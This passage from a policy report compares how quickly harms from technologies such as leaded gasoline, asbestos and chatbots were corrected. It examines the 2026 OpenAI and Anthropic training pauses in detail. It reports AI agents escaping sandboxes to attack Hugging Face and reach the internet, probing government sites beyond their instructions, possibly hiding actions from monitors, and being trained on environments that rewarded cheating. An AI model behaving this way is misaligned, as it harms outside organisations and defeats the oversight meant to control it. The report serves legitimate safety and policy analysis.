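Emotional dependence is also harder to reverse than a faulty update. It can develop with any version of a chatbot, so there may be no safe earlier version to restore, and withdrawing a model can distress the people who rely on it. Existing law was also harder to apply. Regulators could act on the Grok images at once, but the families first had to persuade a judge to treat a chatbot as a product.

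If chatbots had spread more slowly, fewer people would have been exposed to them while courts and legislatures caught up. Belli notes that ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. A slower spread might not have revealed the problem much sooner, however, because the companies already held the conversations. According to Constantin, the records in the Character.AI sale included risk scores the company had assigned to users it had flagged.

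## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their development work after their models broke into other organizations' computers. The pauses were partial and lasted days or weeks, but they are direct tests of whether slowing down helps correct harms. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a kind of score-based training that OpenAI had also used on GPT-4o.

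### OpenAI's summer pause

In July OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let the work resume piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that Astra, the company's next major model, might reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company paused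 reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

Engineers used the time to isolate risky work more strictly and to extend monitoring, which had covered only the runs that OpenAI considered most dangerous. OpenAI now expected staff to stop an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Unlike the two-week pause, this extra computing continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the safeguard.

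OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests modeled on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the attack, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had part of the remedy before July but had not applied it to its own research.

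In its announcements, OpenAI names no outside body that checked the new training safeguards before the large run restarted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack and concluded in a report published on 26 August that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. This suggests that the models' pursuit of high scores was a cause of the attack, and stronger isolation can contain that pursuit but does not remove it.

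### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet from a training run that was supposed to be offline. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

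*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the decision to another disclosure, that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The agents did not appear to have revealed any nonpublic information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

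During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own defenses with teams of AI agents that tried to escape from the research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It abandoned the model that had caused the September incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* evidently counts the 11 days from the incident. Condon dates the wider halt to 25 September, which would make it about six days long.

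One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they had not released a new version, so users still had the flaw months later. The developers released updated versions after OpenAI reported the problem, so the search also helped people outside the company.

OpenAI said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

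Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so some of this harm may have gone unnoticed for about three months. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

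Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Anthropic told Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the purpose was to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen isolation.

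Anthropic built a detector that blocks suspected escape attempts and alerts a person. The company also asked outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment was properly sealed. By 31 August, the cybersecurity evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review. Anthropic restarted most of the work before a planned independent review by METR.

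Anthropic had begun slowing some of its work earlier. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. But Anthropic later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations, where the incidents happened. Months of extra work did not fix that weakness because too little of the work addressed it.

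A separate freeze in April may have done more to address the cause. Anthropic's teams had been creating training environments faster than they could check them, so the company stopped all changes to those in use for about a month. It found problems in more than 10%, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. When automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and training on those environments continued.

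Anthropic tested how much such environments matter by training a model on 80 that were known to reward cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. The experiment supports the idea that repairing faulty training tasks can make later incidents less likely, although simulated attacks may not predict how often real ones occur.

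### Did the summer pause work?

OpenAI's September incident came 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run. Isolating risky work from the internet was one of the goals of the summer pause, and engineers had spent weeks on it, but a model still found a way out. Later tests uncovered more routes. On this evidence, the summer pause did not fix the cause. A longer pause might have exposed some of those flaws earlier if OpenAI had used it to attack its own systems as thoroughly as it did in September.

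The behavior also persisted. According to OpenAI, the scoring in the September run already penalized what the model did, so a failure to discourage the attempt does not alone explain it. OpenAI strengthened both its alignment training and its security during the summer, and Astra's clean test results suggest some improvement. But those tests copied a known incident, and another model can fail in a different situation.

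Detection, however, seems to have become much faster. In July, OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible about a week after the attack ended, and the victim had disclosed the attack first. In September, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert, and staff stopped the run within hours of acknowledging the alert. The model had sent questions to a public chatbot but had not broken into another company. OpenAI paused its other high-risk work within days and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. This is a substantial improvement, even though staff took five times as long to stop the run as the summer procedure allowed.

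Better monitoring also makes incident counts harder to interpret. If a company watches more of its agents' activity, it will record more incidents even if the agents behave no worse. OpenAI's review after July found enough earlier unauthorized activity that the company notified more than 100 organizations. Some of the apparent rise in incidents therefore comes from the discovery of old ones.

Even a reliable count would prove little with so few events. Suppose that serious incidents occur at random, on average once every two months. The chance of at least one in the 23 days before 20 September would then be about 32%. If the summer pause had halved the rate, the chance would still have been about 17%. The incident is therefore only weak evidence against the pause. Two months without an incident would also be weak evidence that the pause had worked, because the chance of that would be 37%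 if nothing had improved and 61% if the rate had halved.

At the same time, the companies changed their models, their monitoring and the amount of work they ran, and no similar laboratory continued unchanged for comparison. Some of the improvements might have been possible without a pause. But OpenAI could search for weaknesses while training was stopped, because its agents could attack the defenses immediately. The scientists who studied leaded gasoline during the 1925 pause had no similarly fast way to learn how years of exposure would affect children.

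### Who decided when to restart

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's argument that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Both companies roughly followed this approach by restarting work as they judged it ready, but they also set the standards they were judging it against.

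The companies' earlier promises had not bound them very tightly. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, partly because competitors might continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this change and quotes a White House official who said OpenAI's decision to tell the government about its delay was voluntary. In July, experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause, but OpenAI was responsible for judging whether they had.

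A company that pauses alone loses time while its competitors keep working. OpenAI began releasing Astra within a week of restarting its large run, so it lost some time to the summer delay but not its next flagship model. It gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Public attention and the risk of legal action give companies a reason to pause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The accusations remain unproven.

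### Evaluators inside the companies

In September both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The Hugging Face attack happened long before outsiders would usually have received the model to test. Outsiders had also worked under tight restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published in June.

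Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, listing four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
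| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture problems such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

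Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the September promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly. METR has no access to customer data or the design of the models. Experts also worry about both companies choosing their own evaluators.

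OpenAI's version is more limited. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, accused it of quietly retreating from its promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen them.

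Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. He quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential condition of the work.

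All these arrangements began after the companies had restarted most of the paused training, so no embedded evaluator had checked the safeguards beforehand. The six-week study described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* could end around the end of 2026 if it began promptly, but Apollo's team will probably be at OpenAI until at least March 2027.

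## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table lists the main cases roughly in order of correction lag, with those not clearly corrected at the end. A harm counts as substantially corrected when it, or exposure to its cause, has fallen by about half, or when the product has gone out of use. "Disputed" marks dates that reasonable people could place months or decades apart.

| Case | First credible evidence | First binding action | Substantial correction | Total lag | Slowest step |
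|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | April 2025 | None | April 2025 | 5 days | None stood out |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | November 2018 (instructions to pilots) | March 2019 (grounding) | 4½ months | Decision |
| RotaShield | 1998 trials or 1999 reports (disputed) | None (maker withdrew it) | October 1999 | 3 to 14 months | Detection |
| Vioxx | March 2000 | None (maker withdrew it) | September 2004 | 4½ years | Acceptance |
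| Thalidomide, West Germany | First affected births, from late 1956 (disputed) | None (maker withdrew it) | November 1961 | Almost 5 years | Detection |
| Illegal CFC-11 | 2013 | Already banned | 2019 | About 6 years | Detection |
| Ephedra, US | By 1997 | 2003 (state bans) | 2004 | 7 years | Decision |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (US spray cans) | Early 1990s | Almost 20 years | Decision |
| Leaded gasoline, New Zealand | 1974 | 1986 | By 1996 | Up to 22 years | Decision |
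| Asbestos, US | 1898 or mid-1960s (disputed) | Early 1970s (workplace limits) | 1980s | More than 80 years, or about 20 | Decision |
| Leaded gasoline, US | 1925 or 1965 (disputed) | Early 1970s | About 1980 | 55 years, or 15 | Detection |
| Cigarettes, US | 1950 | 1966 (warnings) | About 2005 | 55 years | Decision |
| Road deaths, Britain | By 1926 (disputed) | 1935 (30 mph limit) | Mid-1990s | About 70 years | Decision |
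| Leaded aviation fuel, US | 2006 (petition) | None nationally | Not yet | 20 years so far | Decision |
| Social media and adolescents | 2018 to 2022 (disputed) | December 2025 (Australia) | Not yet | 4 to 8 years so far | Acceptance |
| Chatbots and self-harm | October 2024 | November 2025 (New York) | Not shown | About 2 years so far | Decision |
| Sexualized Grok images | December 2025 | January 2026 (Indonesia) | Not shown | About 11 months so far | Implementation |
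| AI agents escaping tests | July 2026 | None | Not shown | About 5 months so far | Implementation |

The starting date matters most for lead and asbestos. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Doctors identified the lung disease asbestosis between 1906 and 1929, and linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma in 1960. The time to correction could be counted from each of these discoveries. The agency calls this pattern "harm expansion" and also finds it in tobacco, lead and radiation. British road deaths raise a different problem, because the risk per mile fell long before the yearly total did.

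Decision was the slowest step in nine of the 18 cases, and detection in four. These labels involve some judgment, since an official who does not want to act can keep doubting the evidence, which makes a slow decision look like slow acceptance. But the pattern matches the European Environment Agency's 2001 conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

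### Four explanations for the delay

In these cases, how fast a product spread explains little about how long its harms took to correct. American leaded gasoline best fits a link between fast spread and slow correction. At least 70% of the country's gasoline contained lead within about fifteen years of the launch, and removing it took decades. GPT-4o's flattering update fits worst, because it reached hundreds of millions of people almost at once and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The speed of spread did affect how much harm each delay caused.

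Rapid change may also slow acceptance that a technology is harmful. The European Environment Agency notes that by the time researchers have confirmed a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume the new version is safe. Smokers could assume this about filtered and low-tar cigarettes. AI companies replace their models far more often than tobacco companies changed cigarettes, so evidence about a model may seem out of date by the time it is published. This is a reason to replace products less often, which is a different policy from letting fewer people use them.

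The visibility and immediacy of a harm better explain the quick cases. RotaShield fits this explanation best, since an infant's bowel obstruction within days of a dose is hard to miss. British road deaths fit it worst, since the government was publishing weekly totals by 1934, yet the yearly toll took another sixty years to halve. Ozone loss, which nobody could see, had a lag less than a third as long.

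Producers may also give up a harmful product sooner if they have a substitute and a reason to switch. This happened with American leaded gasoline after 1970, when General Motors had sold its share of the additive business and needed lead-free fuel for its catalytic converters. RotaShield again fits worst, because its manufacturer withdrew it although American parents had no other rotavirus vaccine for years. Whether a substitute exists also depends partly on decisions, as the CFC case showed. The European Environment Agency argues that leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs were cheap because their prices left out the harm they did, which discouraged people from developing alternatives.

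The two CFC cases give the best evidence that harms are corrected faster when a body with the power to act already exists. After the warning of 1974, governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty. After scientists reported the illegal CFC-11 in 2018, emissions fell within two years, because the ban was already in place. Vioxx fits this pattern least well, because the FDA could have withdrawn its approval at any time after the first heart attack results, but the drug stayed on sale for another four and a half years, until Merck withdrew it.

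Eighteen cases can't show how much weight each explanation deserves, especially when three involve lead and four involve AI. They do suggest that how much a company would lose by stopping matters a great deal. OpenAI lost little by restoring an older model, and CFCs brought DuPont only about 2% of its revenue, while the tobacco companies would have had to give up their main product. But Merck eventually withdrew a very profitable drug, so this is not a firm rule.

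### When extra time helped

Time or more data usually helped when the main obstacle was detecting the harm. Officials used the RotaShield pause to find out whether the vaccine caused bowel obstructions, and they had an answer in about three months. Years of air measurements let scientists distinguish newly produced CFC-11 from leaks of older CFC-11. But research in the forty years after the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline revealed little about its harms, because most of the researchers worked for the industry.

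Additional research can go to harms that are already well known instead of to gaps in knowledge. For the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance* (2013), Philippe Grandjean counted journal articles on seven substances from the 2001 report, including asbestos, benzene and the industrial chemicals called PCBs. Their dangers were well known by 2000, and governments had banned some of the substances decades earlier. Yet of the 14,816 articles published since 1899 with these substances in their titles, 5,876 (about 40%) appeared between 2000 and 2009. The growth of scientific publishing as a whole in those years explains part of this share.

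Comparing chemicals within the same decade avoids that problem. Lead had 8,926 links to articles in a database of the scientific literature, while dibromochloropropane (DBCP), a pesticide the agency also studied, had 41. An American review in 1984 found that 78% of the most commonly produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal data on toxicity. A follow-up in 1998 found little improvement, presumably because nobody was required to do the tests.

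Where people were slow to accept the evidence or to decide, companies often profited from the delay. The tobacco companies, Boeing and Merck kept selling their products in the meantime, and Associated Octel lobbied New Zealand's government while it hesitated over lead.

There are exceptions, including two cases in which someone was gathering evidence that could end the dispute. Talks on CFCs had stalled in the early 1980s, and the measurement of the Antarctic ozone hole did much to restart them. The hole became clear only after years of growing damage. Some of the delay over aviation fuel has been used to test replacements, which might make engines fail if they were adopted untested.

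### A history written from disasters

Most of these cases are well known because something went badly wrong, so they are a biased sample. The best-known collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013), has the same bias.

The European Environment Agency asked experts to write 14 case studies for the first volume, on subjects from overfishing to mad cow disease. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that they had to identify the first credible scientific warning and say what regulators did or failed to do about it. They also described the costs and benefits and drew lessons. An author who starts from a known disaster and looks back for the first warning will usually find one. It is much harder to say how many equally credible warnings from the same year were not followed by harm.

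The European Environment Agency chose the topics of the second volume with advice from its scientific committee and from members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The chapter authors had studied their subjects extensively and had often taken part in the events. Herbert Needleman, for example, helped write the chapter on leaded gasoline. Other experts reviewed the chapters, but their reviews could not make up for cases that had been left out.

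The first volume's twelve lessons include monitoring health and the environment over the long term, testing products under real-world conditions, and comparing them with alternatives. Others are that regulators should stay independent of interested parties and avoid "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern. In the second volume's chapters on health hazards, the European Environment Agency found that the evidence had justified much earlier action and that businesses had been slow to respond and sometimes obstructive. The agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

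These lessons agree well with the table above, but that is weak confirmation because both include lead, asbestos, CFCs and tobacco smoke. In its 2001 conclusions, the European Environment Agency accepted that nobody could have foreseen some of the harms, although regulators had ignored even "loud and late" warnings of others.

### The chapter on false alarms

Industry and other critics of precaution argue that acting on early warnings leads governments to restrict harmless products. While preparing the first volume, the agency invited industry representatives to send examples, but found none suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched systematically for such cases for their chapter in the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

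They collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation, many of them from a few books critical of environmental rules. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

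| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No regulator ever acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. In January 1976, twelve American soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to some experts, the head of the Center for Disease Control discussed this option during a break but rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

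About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the program in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among others, which implies 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated. The pandemic never came. The program's harm came from rushing out a remedy, so the case supports introducing new products slowly as much as it supports worries about excessive caution.

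Saccharin is a better example of a product that regulators restricted by mistake. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning because saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the tumors did not apply to humans, and Congress removed the requirement in 2000. American regulators also stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s and did not resume until the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but the saccharin warning lasted 23 years, so false alarms can also take a long time to correct.

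Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. They also think the mistakes did some good. Research on Guillain-Barré syndrome increased after 1976, for example, and doubts about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

### What the critics say

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticized an earlier version of the analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that its questionable criteria could classify even nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as established causes. This could explain why the study found so few false alarms. The later chapter acknowledges that other researchers might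 sort the cases somewhat differently but maintains the main result.

The definition also has a large effect on the share of false alarms. The four false alarms are one in 22 of all 88 cases, but one in eight of the 32 in which the chapter reached a clear verdict, either a real risk or a false alarm. If half of the 32 unsettled cases had also been mistaken regulation, 20 of the 64 cases in these three groups would be false alarms, or nearly a third. Many of the unsettled questions may never be answered, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

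The Scientific Alliance, a British group, complained on Cambridge Network that the definition left out scares in which no regulator acted, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism. The complaint is fair, because the claim led some parents to refuse the vaccine even though governments did not act on it. But the group was wrong to say that Hansen and Tickner considered the vaccine question open. They had listed the MMR claim among the alarms that regulators never acted on and reported that large studies had found no link.

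R. L. Maynard raised a more basic difficulty in a review of the 2001 European Environment Agency report. If a company abandons a drug early because a laboratory test suggests that it damages genes, nobody can find out whether it would have harmed patients. The better a precaution works, the less evidence there may be that it was unnecessary. Maynard wrote that the report clearly reflects a belief that regulators often get things wrong, but that we have no way of knowing how often they get things right.

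We can't calculate that missing rate from the list of 88, because it contains complaints about regulation rather than all the decisions regulators made on uncertain evidence. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that officials had concentrated on avoiding false alarms, which would make false alarms rare. The European Environment Agency accepts that acting on weaker evidence would produce more of them, and thinks this is justified because a government can cancel a mistaken rule but can't undo irreversible damage. That argument is strong for persistent pollution but weaker for medicines, since the death of a child for lack of a vaccine is also irreversible.

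### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would list warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow all of them. It would include feared harms that never came and harms that people corrected before they became famous. Suppose scientists raise 100 warnings, 40 prove true, and companies or regulators correct 30 of those harms within five years. A historian who studies well-known disasters will mostly find the other 10 and conclude that correction takes decades, although three-quarters of the harms were corrected quickly.

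Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes an attempt by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University to avoid some of this bias. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed, and judged them a generation later, when more was known. This is much fairer than starting from disasters, but it still omits dangers that never became public controversies, including harms that faded because a product went out of fashion or a factory changed its process for unrelated reasons. To find those, researchers would need records kept without any particular fear in mind, such as death registers or regular air measurements.

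The study of 462 withdrawn medicines by Onakpoya and colleagues comes closer to a full list of cases in one field. The median lag was six years, far shorter than for lead and cigarettes, although the study leaves out harmful medicines that stayed on sale. This suggests that corrections are usually faster than in the famous cases, at least where a regulator can withdraw the product.

The table above is not a representative sample either. It deliberately includes both quick and slow cases, so the average of its lags would not show how long correction usually takes. The AI cases are also biased toward short lags, because a harm first noticed in 2024 cannot yet have a lag of ten years. The difference between five days for GPT-4o and 55 years for cigarettes therefore does not show that AI harms are generally easier to correct.

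### The same technology at another speed

Even a perfect sample would not show directly how slower spread would have changed the outcome, because each technology spread through the world only once, at one speed. Products usually spread fast because they are cheap and useful, which also makes people reluctant to give them up. If fast-spreading products prove hard to correct, the reason may be their usefulness rather than their speed.

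Comparisons between places help with parts of the question. Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that received Facebook at different times, but they measured the harm, not how long it took to correct. Leaded gasoline is better for comparing institutions. Japan had almost stopped selling it by 1981, while Algeria sold it until 2021. Countries that acted later had access to the same research, so differences in scientific knowledge can't explain a gap of forty years. Britain made wearing seat belts compulsory thirteen years after the Australian state of Victoria did, which is a smaller gap of the same kind. In both cases, though, the technology did not change more slowly in the countries that acted later.

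Thalidomide comes closest to a real comparison of fast and slow adoption, because West Germany sold it widely while Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market. The delay protected Americans, but they learned of the harm from countries where the drug was already on sale. The case therefore shows what one country can gain by waiting while others go ahead, but not how soon anyone would have discovered the harm if every country had waited.

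## What correcting AI harms would need besides time

Deciding was the slowest step in half of the cases compared above, and slowing a technology does not make anyone decide sooner. Someone also has to measure the harm, have a reason to reduce it, and have the power to act. As of December 2026, these three conditions were only partly met for AI.

### What companies have to report

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Members of the public can report incidents too, through a portal linked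 from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

California's AI safety law sets a high threshold for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that an incident generally counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, which an analysis for the California State Assembly puts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running in July. OpenAI therefore had no duty to tell California that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the state agreed that the attack fell below the threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August the company asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California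 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The American vaccine reporting system accepts reports before anyone knows whether the vaccine was to blame, so 15 reports were enough to start the RotaShield investigation. A system that collects reports only after people die will miss most of the near misses that could have helped prevent those deaths.

SB 53 also keeps the reports from the public. Even the copies legislators see may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names. Some secrecy is sensible, because a report may describe a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. But California could do something like NASA, which has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976 and publishes many of them, with names removed, in a searchable database.

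The European Union asks for more in its code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act and which most leading developers have signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists its deadlines for reporting serious incidents: a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm BCLP adds that companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

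These duties have not given regulators a clear picture. In November Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that the European Commission was receiving incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, a problem that reporting duties can't fix. Anthropic found its three break-ins only after searching more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

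The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for it in 2025, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

### Public databases and private conversations

Anyone can consult the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, or the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both rely heavily on news reports, so they work best for harms that journalists notice. They can't show how often a type of incident happens per million users, because they don't record how many people used the product without trouble.

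Counts based on public disclosures also make secretive companies look safe. In July, KQED reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. By October, Virkkunen was also citing incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A count made in July would have shown no incidents for Google DeepMind or Meta.

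Outsiders can rarely see chatbot conversations. Belli points out that both the AI Act and SB 53 rely mainly on self-assessment, so the company chooses the test and may even define what counts as harmful behavior. He contrasts this with European food law, which defines "safe" itself and has national authorities take samples to check. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are a step toward outside checks, but the companies chose them and agreed to the terms.

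Researchers also have no regular way to link AI use to health or employment records, although slow harms would probably show up there first.

### Who pays when AI does harm

A company has more reason to look for a harm if it will have to pay for it. Lawsuits have already pushed chatbot companies to change their products. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state's attorney general began investigating the Hugging Face attack, then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents at the company.

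Legislators could have made such cases easier to win. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. *California’s SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum) puts the law's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is little for a company that spends billions on computing.

Older laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. A victim can still sue for negligence, though courts have had little chance to decide how much care a developer owes to strangers whose systems its agents might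 enter.

Insurers could add pressure by charging careless companies more. American car insurers pay for crash injuries, so they fund the institute that found high hoods deadlier to pedestrians. But many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a harm has no reason to study it. The exclusion leaves the company to pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful, but only while it has money. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little a plaintiff might be able to collect. Some specialist insurers sell coverage for AI failures, but the market is young and they have few past claims to base prices on.

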